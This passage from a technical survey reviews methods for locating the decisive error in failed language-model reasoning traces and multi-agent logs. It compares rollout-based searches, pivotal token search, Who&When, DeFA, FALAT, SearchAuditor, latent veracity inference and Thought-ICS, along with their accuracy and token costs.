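The researchers also replayed a binary search on stored rollouts for 818 traces from the smaller model. The search came within two steps of the reference point in 80.4% of the traces and checked an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. The small number of prefixes is encouraging, but the result is weak evidence of accuracy because the same rollouts had defined the reference points. Here too, a success rate "at or below 0.1" meant no successes, because each prefix had four or eight rollouts and one success in eight is already 12.5%.

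Two other limits affect the reference points. Each rollout stopped after 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000, so a prefix that needed more than 4,096 tokens to recover counted as lost. When a second collection used more rollouts on 815 of the same traces, 84 traces changed category.

### Searching for sharp changes

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, uses rollouts to look for sudden changes in the success rate in either direction. Its procedure, pivotal token search, compares the success rate at the start and end of a stretch of text. If the rates differ by less than a set threshold, it leaves the stretch alone. Otherwise it splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. A token that by itself changes the rate by at least the threshold is pivotal.

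Unlike a plain binary search, this procedure can explore both halves and return several locations. It can still miss a drop in the success rate that recovers within one segment, because the rates at the two ends may be similar. According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success rate is "near-monotone".

Trace B, the earlier example that is broken at steps 3 to 9 and again from step 14, shows how serious the omission can be. Suppose the success rate is 80% wherever the trace is sound and 10% wherever it is broken, and the gap is set to 20 points. The rate is 80% at the question and 10% at both step 8 and step 16. The procedure splits the first half and finds the fall at step 3. It never splits the second half, so it misses both the recovery at step 10 and the fall at step 14 that led to the wrong answer. With the same numbers, it returns step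 12 in trace A and step 7 in trace C, as the plain search did.

The report's illustration contains a reversal of this kind. GPT-4o begins a competition problem with a 31% chance of success. The word "negative" shifts the solution from possible failure to likely success, and a later token puts it at risk again. Comparing only the chance of success before the first change with the chance after the second could show little difference. The illustration avoids this problem by using 529 rollouts at every token to estimate the chance of success.

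A sharp fall in the chance of success does not always mean an error, either. In another example, the model can clear the fractions in an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but the model is more reliable when it cross-multiplies, so starting on the other method lowers its chance of success. Identifying such choices suits the report's purpose of training the model towards choices that work for it, but someone looking for errors would have to check each pivotal token by hand.

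Detecting a change in the success rate also takes more rollouts than detecting any success. When the true rate is near one half, the difference between two estimates based on eight rollouts apiece has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, larger than the 20-point gap in the example. With 100 rollouts per estimate, the standard error is about 7 points.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took 100 rollouts at every sentence of 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so scanning one takes around 14,000 rollouts, while a binary search would take about 800. A full scan can miss a fall and recovery only if both happen within a single sentence, or if the change is too small to distinguish from noise.

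One trace contains a dip in the success rate that a coarser search could miss. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. Someone who tested only sentences 5 and 13 might find similar rates and conclude that nothing had happened between them.

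The jump in success rate also comes long before the model identifies its mistake. It calculates the answer of 19 in sentences 34 to 41, finds the conflict with 20 soon afterwards, and states at sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count. A checker using rollouts would place the recovery at sentence 13, while one reading the text for an explicit correction would place it about 50 sentences later. Bogdan and colleagues did not formally study error correction, so it is unknown how often the gap is this large.

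## Tests of methods for locating the decisive error

Rollouts can show where a model's chance of success falls, but finding out what went wrong still requires reading the text. Several methods have a language model read a failed attempt and name the step responsible. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on the logs of agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code. To score a method, researchers must first decide which step was decisive, and they differ in how they treat errors that the agent later repaired.

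### What makes a step decisive

Several later papers build on the definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied process reward models.) Their dataset, Who&When, contains failed logs from teams of agents. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the log $\tau$ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Replacing a mistake at step $t$ with a correct action gives a modified log, $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

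$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

The result depends on what happens after step $t$. In the modified log, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting one step also removes every later mistake, so the decisive error is always the first error. Trace B, one of the 16-step examples, has an error at step 3 that the model repairs at step 10, and another at step 14 that makes the answer wrong. Correcting step 3 and adjusting everything after it makes the trace succeed, so the error at step 3 is decisive even though the model repaired it. Even an unused remark such as "15 × 8 is 125" would count as decisive if it were the first error.

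Zhang and colleagues probably meant something narrower, since they write that not all mistakes lead to failure. In their guidelines, they told annotators to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps. The annotators did not replace any actions.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead considers what would happen with execution "continuing from the corrected state". In trace B, correcting step 14 leaves only two steps that could still go wrong. Correcting step 3 helps only if the new continuation avoids the mistake at step 14. Suppose it does so 60% of the time. The model repaired step 3 by itself, so a new continuation from the uncorrected step might also succeed about 60% of the time, in which case the success would come from the second attempt rather than the correction.

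A fair test would run both versions, as in the experiments with inserted errors. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states a similar requirement in its title. DeFA uses a language model to judge whether the correction would have worked, without running either version. If several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each one explains the failure, which favours step 14 in trace B.

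In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,243 logs of failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. They define the critical step as the earliest decision that establishes the cause of the failure. Correcting it must make it possible for competent later steps to reach the right answer, but need not guarantee that they do. They discarded logs in which several independent errors mattered about equally. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) include such cases in their definition by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right answer.

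The table shows the results of applying the four rules to trace B and to a trace in which a model miscounts both the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 15 and answers 32 + 20 − 7 = 45.

| Definition | Trace B | 32 + 20 − 7 = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, read literally | step 3 | the 32 |
| Deng and colleagues | step 14, and possibly step 3 | the 32, if the new continuation gets the 6 right |
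| Liang and colleagues | step 14 | discarded |
| Rafi and colleagues | step 14 | the 32 and the 7 |

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues took 213 failed attempts by the model Kimi-K2.6, kept each log up to the step their method had identified, added instructions for a repair, and let the agent continue. It reached the right answer in 17.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% when it started again from the question and 5.6% when it was given only a general hint to reconsider at the same step. Specific instructions helped, but more than four fifths of the attempts still failed. Some of the identified steps were surely wrong, and the questions were hard, but a definition that requires success after the correction may still leave many failed logs with no decisive step.

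### The 2025 comparison with GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half it considers more likely to contain the mistake, then sees only that half and chooses again.

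Of the 184 logs, 126 came from teams that an algorithm had assembled and had at most 10 steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and had up to 130 steps. The table shows how often each method named the exact step annotated when GPT-4o was also given the right answer to the question.

| Method | Generated systems | Hand-built system | Tokens per hand-built log |
|---|---|---|---|
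| Binary search | 23.98% | 6.90% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 25.51% | 7.02% | 87,720 |
| All at once | 12.50% | 5.26% | 17,106 |
| Random choice | 19.06% | 4.16% | – |

On the hand-built logs, binary search and the step-by-step method probably found four errors each. Four out of 58 is 6.90% and four out of 57 is 7.02%, so the gap in their scores seems to come from one missing log. When they weren't given the right answer, all three methods did worse than random choice on the generated logs, where binary search scored 16.59%.

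In this binary search, GPT-4o chose the half that it judged to hold the "most critical mistake", whereas the search with the crossing guarantee tests whether the work is sound at the midpoint. A perfect judge would choose the second half of trace B and find step 14, while the plain search returns step 3. But after one wrong choice, the search can't reach the right step and may return a step that isn't a mistake. In a log of 64 steps, a judge that makes each of the six choices correctly 64% of the time finds the right step only 6.9% of the time. The judge also no longer sees the discarded half, so it can't check a step against earlier results from that half that the step uses.

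The comparison wasn't entirely even. GPT-4o had to answer the binary-search questions in two words without explanation, but it had to give reasons under the other two methods. Those methods became less accurate when Zhang and colleagues removed the request for reasons. The tasks also differed, since the all-at-once prompt was for finding the responsible agent's first mistake, while the step-by-step prompt was for judging whether the latest action contained an error that could hinder the work.

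The token counts are easier to explain. If each of $n$ steps has $T$ tokens, reading the log once takes $nT$. Binary search reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, which adds up to

$$nT\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) \approx 2nT.$$

This matches the measured usage, about twice that of reading the log once. The step-by-step method rereads everything up to the current step, so finding an error at step $i$ takes $T\,i(i+1)/2$. For an error halfway through a 1,000-step log, the method reads about 125,000 steps, counting repeats, compared with 2,000 for binary search.

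Testing the state at each midpoint would take more compute than asking which half holds the mistake, because the checker must read the whole prefix each time. In a 1,000-step trace, the checker reads about 1,000 steps in total if the search ends near the first step and about 9,000 if it ends near the last.

The labels are uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and marked 15% to 30% of their own annotations as uncertain. They discussed these until they agreed, but a method that disagrees with the final label isn't necessarily wrong.

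### The same methods with newer models

Binary search did better than the other two methods when Deng and colleagues repeated the test with three models from 2026. It identified the annotated step in 31.5% to 37.5% of all 184 logs, compared with 22.3% to 27.2% for step-by-step and 14.7% to 17.9% for all-at-once.

Miscounting may partly explain the all-at-once scores. The original all-at-once prompt leaves the model to count the log entries, starting from zero, so it may often have recognised the right entry but given the wrong number. When Deng and colleagues also accepted the step before or after the annotated one, GLM-5.2's all-at-once accuracy rose from 17.9% to 46.7%, while its binary search accuracy rose only from 31.5% to 44.6%.

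Liang and colleagues compared the three methods on their much larger set of search logs, which averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. The models were not given the right answers. The scores count only exact matches with the annotated step.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Input tokens with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.3% | 28.8% | 32.1% | 68,900 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 22.7% | 23.1% | 858,800 |
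| Binary search | 39.0% | 29.1% | 32.8% | 203,300 |

Binary search again found the most errors, but only four to nine more than the all-at-once method in 1,243 logs, and it used about three times as many tokens. For a developer with many logs to check, the small gain doesn't justify the extra tokens.

The step-by-step method probably stopped too soon. With GPT-5.5, it made about 19 calls per log, but the average log has about 37 decision points, and half the critical errors occur after the 58% mark. A judge that must commit to the first mistake that looks serious can't take into account whether the agent later repairs or ignores it.

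All three methods score much higher on inserted errors than on natural ones. Deng and colleagues also tested them on 300 logs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted the errors. Even the simple methods identified the right step in 64% to 72% of these logs. The gap has several causes, including that some of these logs have more than one accepted answer and many are short. But a developer who tested a method only on inserted errors would greatly overestimate its accuracy on natural ones.

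### Tracing the answer back to its sources

A checker can also start from the wrong answer and work backwards. At each wrong step, it checks the earlier results that the step uses. If one of those is also wrong, the checker moves to the step that produced it and does the same there. The search ends at a wrong step whose inputs are all correct.

Suppose that in trace B, every step uses the result of the one before it, except step 10, which discards steps 3 to 9 and starts again from step 2. The answer at step 16 is wrong, as are steps 15 and 14, but step 13 is right. The checker, tracing backward from the answer, therefore returns step 14 after examining four steps. The plain binary search also took four tests, but it returned step 3. Backward tracing never reaches step 3 because the final answer doesn't depend on it.

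Backward tracing works for any number of repairs. The search must end because every move goes to an earlier step. The error it ends at did reach the answer, because every step on the path feeds into the next. If a result has two wrong inputs, the checker can follow both, which in the calculation that gives 45 finds the 32 and the 7. Backward tracing can also find an unrepaired error that began while another error was still active, which no search for crossings can do.

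The checker needs a record of which results each step uses, similar to the reasoning graph of Jia and colleagues. It can then exclude the steps that the model dropped (steps 3 to 9 in trace B), which makes binary search reliable again. Neither FALAT nor DeFA searches this way.

FALAT uses dependencies between steps to rule out steps that are not the decisive error. Before reading the log, a language model lists what could go wrong, based on the question, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong answer. It then summarises the log in sections, picks out suspicious steps, and labels the relation between each pair of them. "Correction" means the later step fixes the earlier one, and "dead end" means nothing later uses the earlier step's output. In trace B, labelling the link from step 3 to step 10 as a correction would rule out step 3. The model keeps the three most suspicious steps, judges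 whether fixing each would have recovered the right answer, and compares its choice with the neighbouring steps.

In June 2026, FALAT's best results on Who&When were 46.0% for the generated systems and 29.1% for the hand-built one. Rafi and colleagues measured each part's contribution with the smaller model GPT-5.4-Mini. Removing the labels between steps lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the generated logs and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the hand-built ones, where the drop amounts to about two logs. Removing the layered summary lowered accuracy more, to 31.7% and 17.2%. The test removed all the labels together, so the contribution of the "correction" and "dead end" labels remains unknown.

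DeFA, published in October 2026, builds a graph of which steps use which earlier results, then a second graph of how suspected errors spread. In one log, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent compares two rankings at step 16 but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is in the table, so the count of shared films given at step 19 is five instead of six. DeFA identifies step 16 as the decisive error.

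Across three models, DeFA named the annotated step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When logs. Deng and colleagues removed parts of the method in tests with GLM-5.2:

| Version of DeFA | Annotated step among the candidates | Annotated step chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.2% | 52.7% |
| Without dividing the log into segments | 75.0% | 44.6% |
| Without the graph of which steps use which | 77.7% | 42.4% |
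| Without the graph of how errors spread | 78.8% | 40.8% |
| Without either graph | 73.4% | 36.4% |
| Same candidates, without the links between errors | 83.2% | 40.2% |

The last row is the best evidence that dependencies help. The model had the same candidates and text, but without the links it chose the right step 12.5 percentage points less often. Even the complete version missed more than a third of the errors that were among its candidates. In the longest logs, with 33 to 130 steps, its accuracy was only 17.2%.

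The gain from FALAT to DeFA is harder to interpret because the papers used different models. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT averaged about 40% over all 184 logs. Plain binary search reached 37.5% with the newer Qwen3.8-Max, so better models account for some of the progress.

Backward tracing has trouble with things an agent failed to do, because they leave no faulty result to trace. Liang and colleagues found that in 22.8% of the search logs, the agent had never looked for the evidence it needed. SearchAuditor splits the question into requirements, identifies those that nothing in the log supports, and finds the earliest decision at which the agent committed itself without checking them. It then reviews the log twice more, once from the beginning and once as a whole, and weighs all three reviews in a final judgement. With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor found the exact step in 44.9% of logs, about 6 percentage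 points more than binary search.

The forward review seems to matter more than the backward one. In a test on 300 logs, replacing the forward review with a second general reading lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 45.0%. Replacing the backward review lowered it to 47.7%, a difference of only four logs, so backward tracing may add little for search agents once other reviews are in place.

### A separate label for every step

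Latent veracity inference, the method of Kim and colleagues, gives each step its own true-or-false label and allows the labels to come in any order, such as true, false, false, true. A trace of 16 steps has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible patterns. The method uses the known right answer to look for a likely pattern.

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the written steps, $v$ a pattern of labels and $y^*$ the right answer. A language model scores each pattern by

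$$R(v) = P(v \mid x, z)\; P(y^* \mid x, z, v).$$

The first factor is how plausible the labels look given the text, and the second is how strongly the labelled text points to the right answer. After a quick first guess, the search flips one random label at a time. It always accepts a flip that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it with probability $[R(v')/R(v)]^{\beta}$, where $v'$ is the new pattern. With $\beta = 1$, it accepts a flip that halves the score half the time. As $\beta$ rises to 10, this falls to about one time in a thousand, so the search explores widely at first and then settles.

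Kim and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, it labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly in artificial logic problems and 84% to 94% in common-sense questions, but only 61% to 75% in grade-school mathematics. They suggest that mathematics is harder because marking a calculation as false doesn't supply the right number, which the model may need in order to judge later steps.

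A method can label most steps correctly and still miss the decisive error. If each of 13 labels is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 13 are right only about half the time. Kim and colleagues also worked mostly with short chains they had deliberately corrupted, and in one test they reversed half the statements. A long reasoning trace has many more steps and far fewer errors per step.

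Using the right answer also affects which errors the method can find. Marking an unused error as false hardly changes the chance of the right answer, so only the first factor can reveal it, though this matters little when the aim is to find the decisive error. Errors that cancel out are a greater problem, because the text already leads to the right answer with every label set to true. In 34 + 20 − 7 = 47, for example, the search is unlikely to mark the 34 or the 7 as false.

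The researchers then trained models on the labels from the search to label new chains without being given the right answer. On logic problems, the trained 8-billion-parameter model labelled about 95% of steps correctly, including in chains longer than those it had trained on. Negating the statements it marked as false raised accuracy on the longest problems from 52% to 81%. Negation works here because each statement is either true or false, which is rarely the case in a mathematical derivation.

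### First-error scores on BIG-Bench Mistake

Reasoning models are much better than older models at finding the first error in a chain of reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues tested them on BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark with five kinds of task. The table gives the share of chains in which each model found the right location.

| Task | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
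| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 53.2% | 64.3% |

The advantage doesn't always come from long reasoning. On arithmetic, the version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons at length scored 76.4%, and the version that doesn't scored 76.0%. On word sorting, they scored 50.8% and 2.8%, respectively.

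These scores are far higher than those on agent logs, but the tasks are also more regular, and a checker can verify each step against fixed rules. The benchmark's target is the first error, whether or not it affects the answer, so a perfect score would not show that a model can tell a repaired error from a decisive one.

### Writing the trace one thought at a time

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, changed how the model writes its trace instead of searching a finished one. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write one complete thought at a time, such as a single observation or calculation. If the final answer is wrong, the program gives the model a numbered list of its thoughts, and the model identifies the first faulty one. The program keeps the thoughts before it and has the model continue from there, repeating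 the process if necessary.

The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary reasoning and quoted the passage they thought was wrong. Three stronger models supplied the reference location of the first error. Cutting the reasoning at the point the model identified left an error-free prefix in 60% to 80% of cases with separate thoughts and 30% to 45% with ordinary reasoning.

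A model could get a perfect score on this measure by always choosing the first thought. The larger models didn't do this, since their choices clustered around the reference step. The reference step is uncertain, because the three stronger models all agreed in only 51% of cases. When they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest choice, which makes the test stricter.

Models reached the right answer two to four times as often when they continued from an error-free prefix as when they continued from one that still contained an error. Some of this difference may arise because models locate errors more easily on problems they are better at solving. When the program flagged the model's wrong answers, accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary reasoning, though part of that gain came from writing separate thoughts.

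Without that information, the model had to judge its own answer, and the process did more harm than good. With one self-check per round, it spoiled 10.9% of initially correct answers and fixed 6.2% of initially wrong ones. The damage was worst when the rounds ran out before the model accepted an answer, and it was also severe when the model judged an answer wrong but could not find a faulty thought. Reverting to the original answer in both cases produced a net gain. The conference summary of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that larger models were better at locating errors but no better at judging whether their answers were right. Searching for the decisive error is therefore much safer when someone already knows that the answer is wrong.

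Thought-ICS looks for the first error, which can be wasteful when the trace later repairs that error. In trace B, it would go back to step 2 and discard the sound work in steps 10 to 13. It also can't help with a trace that already exists.

### What each method returns and what it needs

The methods answer different questions, so a single accuracy figure can't rank them. The results in the table assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

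| Method | What it returns | Main cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the state at midpoints | some crossing | about $\log_2 n$ tests of a prefix | a wrong answer |
| Asking which half holds the mistake | the mistake the judge considers most critical | reading about twice the trace's length | a judge that can compare halves |
| Reading step by step | the first step that looks like a mistake | grows with the square of the error's position | a judge that can ignore minor slips |
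| Tracing back from the answer | the unrepaired errors behind the answer | finding the links, then checking the steps on the path | a complete record of the links |
| Latent veracity inference | a true-or-false label for every step | about 100 to 200 scorings of the whole trace | the right answer, or a trained model |
| Thought-ICS | the first error | one reading and one new ending per round | a trace written in separate thoughts |

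A search based on rollouts finds a different point, the one where the completer stops recovering. Backward tracing best suits someone who wants to know why the answer is wrong, because repaired and unused errors don't lie on the path to the answer. For someone checking a proof, the first unrepaired error matters even if the conclusion is true.

### From agent logs to single-model traces

Agent logs provide a weak test of how methods handle repairs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed logs with AI-assisted annotation. The agents detected a fault in about a third of the logs but never removed its effects. The sample excludes agents that repaired a fault and went on to succeed. A method can score well on such logs without ever having to reject a repaired error, whereas the traces of reasoning models contain many local corrections.

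The same paper reports that faults often occur before the step that human annotators call decisive. The earlier faults may have been harmless, or the annotators may have chosen a visible consequence of a fault instead of the fault itself. Either way, the choice of labels affects which method appears best. The guidelines for Who&When also apply only in part when there is only one agent. Annotators can no longer narrow the search by choosing the agent responsible, and the all-at-once prompt becomes a request for the first error in the whole trace.

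Selecting the logs makes the reported accuracy higher than it would be on unselected failures. Liang and colleagues began with 1,674 failed attempts and discarded about a quarter, including those in which no single step was critical. The same criterion would exclude traces in which several independent errors led to a wrong answer, but a method for everyday use would have to handle them.

Links between steps are also easier to find in agent logs than in reasoning traces, which contain only text. When an agent calls a tool, the log shows the request and the result, and DeFA uses these pairs before it looks for links in meaning. Lee and colleagues' automatic labels for links in reasoning traces were only moderately accurate, and a single missing link can send a backward search to the wrong place. If 90% of the links are right and the path from the answer to the error has 20 of them, the whole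 path is right about 12% of the time.

Length is another obstacle. DeFA was 17.2% accurate on logs of up to 130 steps, while the AIME traces that Chen, Wu and colleagues studied averaged about 190 paragraphs. These lengths aren't directly comparable, because a paragraph of reasoning usually contains less than an agent's step with its tool output. None of the tests on agent logs shows how accurately DeFA or FALAT would locate an error in a mathematical trace of that length.
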